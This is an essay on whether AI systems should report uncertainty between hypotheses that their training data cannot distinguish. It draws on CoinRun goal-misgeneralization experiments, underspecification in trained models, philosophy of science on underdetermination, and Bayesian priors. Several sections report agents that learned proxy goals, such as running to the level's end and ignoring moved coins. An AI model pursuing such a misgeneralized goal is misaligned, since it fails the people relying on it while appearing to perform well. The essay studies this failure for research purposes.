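# Should AI systems report uncertainty about hypotheses their training data cannot distinguish?

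## What does it mean that training data cannot distinguish two hypotheses?

A machine learning system infers a rule from examples. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, some of which give different answers in cases the examples leave out. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses to believe. A hypothesis here is any rule or claim about the world that makes predictions for the inputs a system may meet. Training data cannot distinguish two hypotheses when both fit the data equally well but give different predictions for some other inputs. A person who notices such rival hypotheses can say that either might be right, but most learning systems settle on one rule and apply it everywhere, without marking the cases where a rival would have given another answer. Whether AI systems should divide their confidence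 among the rivals and tell their users so depends partly on what present methods can compute and partly on the much older question of what evidence entitles anyone to believe.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, as a test for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions and the training process strengthens whatever behavior led to reward. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The agent earns a reward only by collecting the coin.

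Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, each with a coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent could still get past obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It did so consistently across training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix each run's random choices).

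The reward was correct, since the agent was rewarded only for reaching coins. But on every training level the way to the coin was also the way to the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of ambiguity. Training is ambiguous between the goal U that it rewards and another goal Ũ if, under every condition that training includes, the same ways of behaving are best for both. Adding a million more levels with the coin on the right would not remove the ambiguity. The paper also proves that if a training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, and U and Ũ diverge badly under other conditions, the method can produce an agent that pursues Ũ under those conditions. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

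"Reach the end" was too coarse a description of what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right, so its rule was closer to "move right" than to "get to the wall". Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall. The system had learned two different proxies for the coin, and the original training levels gave no reason to prefer either proxy to the other or to the coin itself.

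When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

Two percent is not a general threshold, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games and varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, where an agent can score as well as possible on the wrong goal and still score badly on the right one. Under standard training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 percent. In the third game, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. In the theory behind this result, the reward for a level runs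 from 0 to 1. If a share α of the levels is distinguishing, an agent that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α from its average reward. If training may stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with such an agent. Training can therefore fail to use evidence in the data against a rival hypothesis.

### Which rivals matter

Some hypotheses differ in ways that never affect what a system should do. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for a coin. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) gave 1 point. The best course of action for an agent that maximises its points is the same under both schemes, on every possible level. Langosco and colleagues call this "representational unidentifiability", a term from work on inferring goals from behaviour. Which number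 a system has learned makes no practical difference, so a system that reported doubt about it would waste its user's time.

"Experimental unidentifiability" is the troublesome kind. The two hypotheses imply different behaviour, but only on off-support inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the training data never contain. A level with the coin halfway along is one such input.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained on 200,000 bracket strings that fit two rules equally well. One rule accepts a string if its brackets nest properly, and the other accepts it if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The rules disagree on the string ")(", which has equal counts but does not nest. On a test set made up entirely of such strings, a model that has learned the nesting rule rejects everything, and a model that has learned the counting rule accepts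 everything. The training data do not indicate which behaviour to expect.

Uncertainty about which hypothesis is true differs from uncertainty about chance. Suppose a game's designer places the coin at random in each level. Even someone who knows every rule of the game can't say where it will be in the next level. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. For example, a player may not know whether the game rewards collecting coins or reaching the end, but could find out by looking at the scoring code. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models, describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that better data and better algorithms can reduce. New data will help only if they distinguish between the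 hypotheses.

For example, in the standard textbook model of an epidemic, each infected person passes the disease to β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. The rate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 if β = 0.3 and D = 5, and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if β = 0.2 and D = 10. The two early curves are almost identical, but the model predicts that the disease eventually infects about 58 percent of the population in the first case and about 80 percent in the second.

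*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ties. Some come from small or noisy samples and fade as the sample grows, while structural ties persist however much data of the same type is added. Early case counts leave a structural tie between the two epidemics. A study of how long patients stay infectious or a well-founded assumption about D would break it. The original CoinRun levels also leave a structural tie.

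### Equal scores, different models

Engineers usually judge a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed how much this practice can miss. They call the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct models that perform equally well on held-out data. They ran one pipeline many times, changing little except the random seed, then put the resulting models through stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some way that matters in use.

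In one case, the researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to the 2020 version of the paper, the copies classified 75.9 percent of the ordinary test photographs correctly, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on photographs with blur, pixelation or altered contrast. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that on some of these tests, the copies' accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary photographs. A copy's accuracy on one kind of corruption was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

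In the other case, the team built 100 models on top of BERT, an early language model from Google, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Their scores on the ordinary test were nearly identical, ranging from 0.960 to 0.965. The researchers also measured how closely each model's answers followed associations between gender and occupation, and that correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Someone choosing a model by its test score could not tell whether they were getting one with a correlation twice as strong as another's.

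These experiments are several years old and used models that are small by present standards, so larger models might not have the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that scale helps. Late in training, the predictions of larger language models that differed only in their seed became more similar again, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, roughly as one would expect where there is less data to constrain the predictions. In forecasting, *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally accurate models still give different forecast trajectories.

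Agreement between training runs does not prove that no rival hypothesis fits the training data. Researchers call a set of models trained separately on the same task an ensemble when they use disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty. For a blurred photograph, disagreement among the fifty image classifiers would be informative. A set of CoinRun agents, however, would probably all make the same mistake of treating running right as the goal.

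### Where a rival stands with respect to the learner

What a system can report about a rival hypothesis depends on the learner as well as the data. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses it can represent. A program that fits straight lines to points can represent only straight lines, whatever the points look like. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues saw such a bias when they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. The training mazes gave it no reason to favour colour over shape, or shape over colour. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time, which matched the original target in colour but not in shape.

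A learner can give substantial weight to a rival hypothesis. In the clearest case, it assigns the rival a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) large enough to affect the system's output. For example, a system that gave "reach the coin" a credence of 0.4 and "reach the end" a credence of 0.6 would have uncertainty to report.

Training may also never arrive at a rival that lies inside the hypothesis space. This seems to have happened with "reach the coin" in the original experiment. The agent's network could represent that hypothesis, since networks of the same design learned it once some of the training coins had moved. But ordinary training leaves a network with a single setting of its parameters and does not store the runner-up with a lower credence. Neither the agent's actions nor its critic followed the coin, so the mismatch between them was not a sign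 of doubt about the coin. The agent retained at most a trace of the rival hypothesis. It missed moved coins somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would have, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

Or the rival may lie outside the space. If the agent's pictures left out the coin, no amount of training would produce the rule "go to the coin wherever it is". Scientists can be in a similar position with theories that nobody has thought of yet, which philosophers call unconceived alternatives. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share one list of variables, so their theorems don't cover this case.

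These positions call for different remedies. A learner can express doubt about a rival that already has weight by calculating over its own hypotheses. If training missed the rival, somebody has to search further or train differently. If the learner cannot represent the rival, somebody has to change the learner or its inputs. Behaviour alone may not show which remedy is needed. On a level where the coin has been moved, an agent might run straight to the end because it has a credence of 0.1 in "reach the coin", because it never learned that rule, or because it cannot see coins.

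### Having, reporting and acting on uncertainty

Asking whether an AI system should report its uncertainty assumes that it has some. Having uncertainty is a separate step from deciding how to behave, as an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates. Their program trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and then collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there. The system had the uncertainty once a proprietary algorithm had compared the old images with the new and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to going right and one to getting the coin.

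One version of the agent did not report its uncertainty. It pursued the average of the two candidate rewards and collected the coin in 65.4 percent of the test levels. Another version could ask a human overseer to choose between two images, each typical of a high score under one of the candidates. After further training on the chosen reward, it collected the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. A standard agent reached 59.1 percent, and a simple program that moved right with random jumps reached 55.5 percent. The comparison favors the new method because its agents had seen levels with moved coins before the test and the standard agent had not. The results also cover only one game and come from researchers at the company behind the algorithm.

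An agent with a single goal acts the same way whether a coin is worth 1 point or 10. If the agent averages that goal with another, the value matters, because the goal with the larger numbers has more influence on what the agent does. Whether a difference between hypotheses needs to be reported can therefore depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

A system's reports can also fail to match its uncertainty. A chatbot that ends every answer with "I may be mistaken" does so whether or not it represents any rival hypothesis. A system can also be uncertain without reporting it, even if it counts as honest. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it names the value that the system considers most probable. A system with a credence of 0.51 in one hypothesis and 0.49 in its rival meets that standard by stating only the first, and its user would hear the same answer if the credences were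 0.99 and 0.01.

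## When is the existence of a rival hypothesis a reason to doubt the one we hold?

The existence of a rival can't always be a reason for doubt. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so adding more points never leaves only one. Anyone who gave up a belief whenever a rival fitted the evidence would have to give up every generalisation, and a system that reported every rival would attach the same warning to all its answers. Philosophers of science have argued since the early twentieth century about which rivals should lower our confidence. They mostly had physics in mind, but several of their distinctions also apply to trained systems.

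### Two problems with one name

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford separates two problems that often go by the same name. One of them, holist underdetermination, arises after a prediction fails. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work. If a prediction turns out false, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure does not show which.

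Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, so Leverrier tried the same remedy and proposed a planet called Vulcan, close to the sun. Nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

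In 1951 W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs, even if they have to plead hallucination or revise the laws of logic. Larry Laudan replied in 1990 that people may be able to do this, but nobody has shown that it is always reasonable. Stanford finds this reply too quick, because on Quine's view our standards of reasonableness are also beliefs we could revise.

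Contrastive underdetermination arises when the same evidence supports more than one theory, even if no prediction has failed. Duhem also saw that an experiment refuting the theory that light consists of particles would not prove that light consists of waves, because light might be something else that nobody had imagined.

Both the holist and the contrastive problem occur with trained systems. When a CoinRun agent runs past a coin that has been moved, the cause might be the goal it learned or a failure to recognise the coin in an unfamiliar place. Working out which is a holist problem. Whether the agent should have had doubts beforehand is a contrastive problem, because nothing had gone wrong on the training levels.

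### Permanent and transient ties

The best-known example of hypotheses that no evidence could distinguish comes from Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest. Suppose instead that everything in it drifts in one direction at a constant velocity v, so that a body that would have been at position x(t) at time t is at x(t) + vt. Because v is constant and the same for every body, the drift changes neither the bodies' accelerations nor the distances between them. In Newton's physics, forces determine accelerations, and gravity depends only on masses and distances, so every value of v gives the same observable predictions. Philosophers call such theories empirically equivalent, and call the underdetermination permanent because no possible evidence would end it.

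Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. He argues that a person must believe a theory is empirically adequate to make full use of it, and takes an extra risk by believing more. Many readers think he instead concluded from the existence of equivalent rivals that science must lower its ambitions, which Stanford says is a misreading. Equivalent rivals don't threaten the aim of empirical adequacy, because someone can rely on Newton's theory for every observable prediction without settling the value of v.

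Critics replied that even empirical adequacy goes beyond the evidence, since a theory may fit every observation so far and fail on the next. Van Fraassen accepts that risk as the smallest one that still lets us use our theories. But for a trained system, it is the main risk. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" make different predictions about levels that anyone could build and observe, so they can't both be empirically adequate. Whether a coin is worth 1 point or 10 is closer to the case of Newton's drifting universe, because the answer makes no difference to the best way to play.

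Lawrence Sklar drew attention in 1975 to transient underdetermination, in which present evidence cannot decide between hypotheses but later evidence could. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter from a book on underdetermination in ethics, quotes Sklar's remark that even philosophers who deny the permanent kind will probably admit that the transient kind is "a fact of epistemic life". One of the chapter's examples is cholera. Before the discovery of the bacterium that causes it, the data alone could not settle whether the disease passed from person to person, came from inhaling the products of decay, or was hereditary, and each view had supporters.

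The CoinRun tie is transient in this sense because one level with the coin somewhere else would break it, provided the learner could see which action earned the reward. More levels of the same kind would not break it.

### Laudan and Leplin's objections

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers had made too much of empirical equivalence. One of their arguments is that two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later. What people can observe changes with their instruments. Most theories also need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, and scientists revise these assumptions and add new ones.

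Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, gives the example of the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of particles. The theory allows a kettle on a fire to freeze, but with a probability so small that nobody will ever see it happen. Physicists used other phenomena to distinguish this theory from one that describes heat without mentioning particles, but someone who thought only about kettles might conclude that no practical observation could do so.

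Defenders of underdetermination have two replies. One is to count the auxiliary assumptions as part of the theories, which in the extreme case means comparing entire systems of belief. Samir Okasha pointed out that this makes the conclusion less interesting, because people had worried about the particular theories that scientists accept. The other reply is that a theory is in trouble whenever it has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time. The second reply seems better to me for trained systems, because they have to act at a particular time. An agent on a level where the coin has been moved has to choose where to go, and can't suspend judgement the way a physicist can until someone builds a better instrument.

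Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, describes their example of continental drift. If every region of the earth has moved to a different latitude and longitude, then every region's climate has changed, and iron-bearing rocks of different ages should line up differently with the magnetic pole. Measurements of the rocks support the theory of drift, and so they also support the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. A rival account of climate with no connection to drift would lack this support, even if it made the same predictions about climate.

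Evidence can also follow from a hypothesis without supporting it. Suppose researchers make 1,000 boys read scripture from the age of seven, and find nine years later that all of them have reached puberty. The hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty implies this result, but we would expect it anyway, because nearly all boys reach puberty by sixteen.

Okasha objected that the drift argument relies on two principles that conflict. The first is that evidence for a consequence of a theory supports the theory, and the second is that evidence for a theory supports its other consequences. If both always held, any observation would support any claim. The statement "this emerald is green and the moon is made of cheese" implies that the emerald is green, so a green emerald would support the whole statement, including the claim that the moon is made of cheese. Laudan and Leplin therefore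 need to say when support carries over. In the drift case, a single process explains both the climate and the rocks, while nothing connects the emerald to the moon.

But their conclusion doesn't depend on this example. Norton considers a version of geology in which the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. It has the same observable consequences as ordinary geology, but nothing in the fossils favours that year over any other. Ordinary geologists can use the details of the fossil record to date each era.

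John Earman replied in 1993 that nobody can judge how serious underdetermination is without first choosing a method of inductive reasoning. He chose the Bayesian method, which starts with credences and updates them as evidence comes in. On this approach, hypotheses about unobservable things are more worrying than hypotheses about observable things that nobody has observed yet. He also gave two examples from physics that are harder to dismiss than the drifting universe. One is a version of Newton's theory that replaces the gravitational field with curved spacetime. The other is that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that an observer could not tell apart even by living forever. Earman suggested that "only a lack of imagination on our part" might keep us from finding many more such cases, but he left open how far the problem extends.

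The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describe two later responses to these examples. Norton thinks the two versions of Newton's theory are the same theory in different words. John Manchak found that the problem about the shape of the universe is worse than it looked, because it remains even if the laws we discover locally hold everywhere.

A moved coin is observable, so by Earman's reasoning this is the less worrying kind of case. But that is reassuring only if the relevant evidence eventually arrives, and the original CoinRun training never includes a moved coin.

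### Rivals made to order

Two or three examples from physics do not show that every theory has an equivalent rival, so some philosophers looked for a method that would produce one for any theory. André Kukla discussed several that start from a given theory T. One yields the claim that T is false but all of its observable consequences are true. Another yields the claim that the world obeys T while somebody is observing it and different laws the rest of the time. A third yields the claim that powerful beings are manipulating our experience so that T appears true.

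These recipes do guarantee rivals. Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, objects that they replace the problem of underdetermination with "familiar philosophical chestnuts". The manipulating beings are a version of Descartes' demon, who deceives us about everything. If such a possibility is a reason to doubt atomic theory, it is equally a reason to doubt that there is a table in the room, so it reveals no special weakness in scientific theories. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, describes a general trade-off in which a more sweeping guarantee that rivals exist makes them less of a threat to science in particular.

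Laudan and Leplin objected more specifically to rivals that are parasitic or superfluous. A rival is parasitic if it depends on the original theory for everything it explains and predicts, and superfluous if the part that contradicts the original has no observable consequences. Kukla answered that respectable theories can have these features too. For example, scientists might learn that a theory gives the wrong explanation but keep using it because it predicts well. So the two features count against a rival but don't rule it out.

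Philip Kitcher asked doubters to "give us a rival explanation" before we consider whether it is serious enough to lower our confidence. According to Kyle Stanford's encyclopedia entry, most philosophers of science similarly admit that any theory might have an equivalent rival but will not suspend belief until somebody produces a convincing one. Stanford himself worries that scientists have often failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs. Kitcher's demand also works best when somebody has a motive to look for rivals, as competing scientists do. Ordinary CoinRun training includes no such search, so the lack of a proposed rival is little evidence that none exists.

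In the CoinRun case, somebody has produced a rival hypothesis, "reach the end", and the other usual reasons for dismissing underdetermination do not help much either. The two hypotheses differ in observable ways, so an engineer could test which is right in an afternoon, but until someone does, the agent has to act without knowing. The rival also casts doubt only on what this game rewards, not on the existence of tables or atoms.

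### "Reach the coin until 2030"

It would be absurd for a system to warn its users that the game might reward reaching the coin until the end of 2029 and reaching the end of the level from then on. Yet every training level fits this hypothesis. It is also concrete, it would change what the agent ought to do, and the tie is temporary, since anyone could check in 2030.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) follows Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" in defining "grue" as green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every green emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Goodman argued that grue seems artificial, with a date built into it, only relative to our language. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green thereafter. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have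 to define green as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter, so green would be the complicated idea for them. Goodman thought we prefer "green" because it is entrenched in our language, not because of any language-independent fact about the world.

Aaronson and colleagues describe a similar case in machine learning. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. The data fit both the rule "answer correctly" and the rule "answer correctly if that pixel is red, and give the opposite answer if it is yellow". A network could represent either rule about equally easily. They favour hypotheses that depend on as few features of the input as possible, which counts against the pixel rule and against grue. This preference doesn't help with CoinRun, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" each depend on the position of one thing.

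We can't reliably predict what a network will learn from how odd a rule sounds in English. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses image classifiers that change their answer after tiny alterations to a picture, partly because they rely on features that people find incomprehensible. We may notice green and not grue because doing so was useful to our ancestors. Networks have no such ancestry, so a pattern that seems contrived to us may be easy for them to learn.

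The better objection to the 2030 rival is that nothing favours that year. A switch in 2031 or 2047 fits the training levels equally well, and a similar switch could be added to any learned rule. A user who received the warning would learn nothing specific to this agent and could do nothing before 2030 except wait. The CoinRun agent also sees only the screen, so if nothing on it shows the year, the agent could not follow the rule.

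### What makes a rival serious

To be a reason for doubt, a rival hypothesis should make a difference on inputs that the system may plausibly receive. This excludes the coin worth 10 points, and it makes "reach the end" unimportant if the coin will always be on the right. A person or procedure should also be able to state the rival clearly enough to name an input on which the two hypotheses disagree. "Something else might be true" is too vague for that, although it may still be a good reason for general caution. Finally, besides the rival's fit with the data, there should be a reason to take it seriously that would not apply equally to endless variations on it. There is such a reason for "reach the end", since many platform games reward players for finishing a level, but there is none for the 2030 rival.

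The need for an independent reason is the hardest of these to apply, because a rival can look like grue and still be serious. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) mentions that experimenters sometimes ask whether their device was malfunctioning on a certain day. A scientist could explain away almost any result by assuming that it was, but the assumption deserves attention if the laboratory had a power cut that day. The same difficulty arises for a model that recommends drug doses and has learned only from adult patients. The hypothesis "this rule works for adults, but children need a different one" has the same form as grue, with age in place of the date, and gets all its predictions about adults from the original rule. Doctors would still take it seriously, because they know that children's bodies process many drugs differently.

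*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes a test that relies less on judgement. It counts models as rivals if they could have come from the same model-selection process, since such models should fit the data about equally well and reflect the background knowledge that researchers built into the process. This would exclude most grue-like rules, which no ordinary training run is likely to produce. But it might exclude too much. The original CoinRun agents consistently ignored moved coins, whichever random seed the researchers used, so "reach the coin", the rule the designers wanted, might not count as a rival to what the agents had learned.

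Laudan and Leplin argue that hypotheses with the same consequences may differ in support, and this ground for dismissing a rival can still apply in a case like CoinRun. If even equivalent theories can differ in support, so can two hypotheses that merely agree on the training levels. An agent trained only on those levels has no other evidence to use. A model also trained on a large amount of text about video games would have evidence that coins usually earn points and that finishing a level usually does too, and it could reasonably rate one hypothesis as more likely than the other.

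## How should credence be divided among hypotheses that fit equally well?

Someone who takes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" seriously still has to decide how much credence to give each. In the standard Bayesian account of how evidence should change credences, Bayes' theorem is used to calculate the posterior, the credence in a hypothesis after seeing the data, from the prior, the credence before seeing them. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the ratio of their credences stays the same.

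### Ten thousand levels that change nothing

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior, and P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if H is true. Write the theorem once for each of two hypotheses and divide one equation by the other. P(E) cancels, which leaves

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

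If both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors.

Suppose a learner starts with a credence of 0.8 in "coin" and 0.2 in "end". On an ordinary level, the character touches the coin at the far wall and a reward arrives. Both hypotheses gave this result a probability of 1, so its overall probability, P(E), is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and the posterior for "coin" is 0.8 × 1 / 1 = 0.8. After ten thousand such levels, the credences are still 0.8 and 0.2. They would also stay the same if the reward arrived only 90 percent of the time under either hypothesis. Any particular record of hits and misses would then be extremely improbable, but equally improbable under both hypotheses, so its probability would cancel when the posterior was calculated.

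Both credences can rise, though. Suppose the learner starts with credence 0.5 that rewards come at random, 0.4 in "coin" and 0.1 in "end". The levels soon rule out random rewards, and the other two credences rise to 0.8 and 0.2. The learner is twice as confident in each, but "coin" is still four times as probable as "end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes preserving such ratios as the essence of Bayesian updating. Someone who hears that the learner is 80 percent confident in "coin" after ten thousand levels may well wrongly assume that the levels favoured it over "end".

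One level with the coin halfway along can distinguish the two hypotheses, which the ten thousand earlier levels could not. If the reward arrives when the character touches the coin, an event with probability 0 under "end", the credence in "coin" goes to 1. If the learner instead reads the reward correctly only 95 percent of the time, the likelihoods differ by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A reward at the coin then moves the odds on "coin" from 4:1 to 76:1, a credence of about 0.99. No reward at the coin moves them to 4:19, a credence of 0.17, and a second such level lowers it to about 0.01. Evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses soon outweighs the prior, unless the prior was 0, in which case the posterior stays 0.

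Two hypotheses fit equally well only if they make the data equally likely. It isn't enough that the data contradicts neither. Suppose a learner gives "coin" a credence of 0.8 and "finish" 0.2. It thinks a designer who rewards coins would have a one-half chance of putting every coin at the end, while a designer who rewards finishing would always mark the finish with a coin. The layout is then evidence for "finish", and since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the credence in "coin" drops to two thirds. The learner can make this update only once, because the layout is a single design decision. The size of the update also depends on the one-half figure, which is an assumption about designers.

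### Equal shares

Philosophers disagree about which priors are allowed. Subjective Bayesians accept any that obey the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free of bias. Many of them defend the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in two hypotheses when the evidence supports neither more than the other. Under this principle, "coin" and "end of level" each get a credence of one half.

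But "end of level" covers two different rules, "far right" and "end wall", as Langosco and colleagues found when they let their agent run through the end wall. If we list these separately and give each of the three hypotheses equal credence, the credence in "coin" falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though nobody has learned anything about the game. Someone who preferred the coin could raise it again by splitting "coin" into "touch the coin" and "touch anything gold".

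In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) recalls an example that John Maynard Keynes published in 1921. If a man comes from either France or the British Isles, the principle of indifference gives France a probability of 1/2. Dividing the British Isles into Ireland and Great Britain lowers that probability to 1/3.

Norton argues that none of the lists has to be the right one, using a puzzle from Richard von Mises. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our credence evenly over that ratio, the probability that there is more wine than water is 1/3. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread our credence evenly over that ratio instead, the probability that there is more wine than water is 2/3. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid comes first, so no feature of either could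 make it the right one to use.

Roger White thinks these paradoxes come from misapplying the principle. It yields equal credences only after someone has judged that the evidence supports two hypotheses equally, and he thinks the judgements behind the paradoxes contradict each other. In CoinRun, if the evidence supports "coin" exactly as much as "end of level" and also exactly as much as "end wall", then it supports "end of level" no more than one of the two ways in which it could be true. That is hard to accept when the other way is also a live possibility. White's reply saves the principle, but the learner still needs some way to find out which judgement was wrong. We can judge that the evidence supports each face of a die equally because swapping the faces' labels would change nothing important, but a coin and a wall have no such symmetry.

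Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, avoids the contradiction by fixing the list of possibilities in advance. He divides credence equally among the most specific possibilities that the agent can express, and argues that this limits the worst-case loss. An agent with credence p in the true hypothesis incurs a loss of −log p, so confident mistakes bring the largest losses. With credences of 0.8 in "coin" and 0.2 in "end", the loss is 0.22 if "coin" is true and 1.61 if "end" is true, while equal credences give a loss of 0.69 either way. Williamson accepts that the principle "goes well beyond the evidence" and defends it as a precaution. The result still depends on the agent's vocabulary, since a learner whose designers gave it separate terms for the wall and the right-hand edge would assign the coin 1/3 rather than 1/2.

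Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, argues instead that a concern for accuracy requires someone with no evidence to hold equal credences. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that such credences would make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose three levels have moved coins, and each coin either gives a reward or does not. Each of the eight possible sequences of results gets a credence of 1/8. If the first two coins give rewards, two equally probable sequences remain, one in which the third coin gives a reward and one in which it doesn't. The credence that the third coin will give a reward is therefore 1/2, as it was at the start. With more levels, it would still be 1/2 after a thousand rewards in a row. An agent that had divided its credence equally between the two general rules would have learned from the first level which was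 right.

Norton concludes that equal probabilities are appropriate only for people who already know enough to pick the right list of hypotheses. He regards the principle of indifference as nearly a platitude, and blames the paradoxes on the assumption that ignorance is a probability. Someone who has no idea whether a claim is true has the same attitude to the claim and to its negation. They also have the same attitude to "far right or end wall" as to "far right" and "end wall" separately. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of the whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton therefore gives every claim that might be true or false the same ignorance value, which is not a number, so splitting a hypothesis doesn't change the value assigned to it or to any other.

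Norton acknowledges that his state of ignorance does not respond to Bayesian updating, and an agent could not use it to calculate which action has the best expected reward. Despite these serious limitations, his criticism of equal shares seems right, because the same credence of 1/2 can come from studying a fair coin or from knowing nothing at all. Some philosophers use sets of probabilities to distinguish the two cases, but Norton doubts that these represent ignorance properly either.

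### Shorter descriptions

Equal shares also fail for an endless list of rivals such as "reach the coin until 2030", because infinitely many equal shares add up to more than 1. Simplicity priors avoid this by giving complicated hypotheses less credence. The usual method is to write each hypothesis as a string of bits and give it a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the length of its shortest description, so every extra bit halves the weight. If "coin" takes 10 bits and "end" takes 12, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives credences of 0.8 and 0.2. Picking one switch date out of 1,024 takes another 10 bits, plus a few to describe the switch. Each dated version of the coin rule therefore has less than a thousandth of the original's weight, and all 1,024 together have less weight than the original.

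Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious prior of this kind in 1964. In his definition, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, receives random bits as input. The prior probability of some data is the probability that the machine's output begins with those data. A given program of n bits turns up with probability 2 to the power −n, so short programs contribute most. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* writes the prior as a sum over programs and presents it as a compromise between Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations, and a principle of indifference associated with Epicurus. If the data come from a process that a computer could simulate, Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

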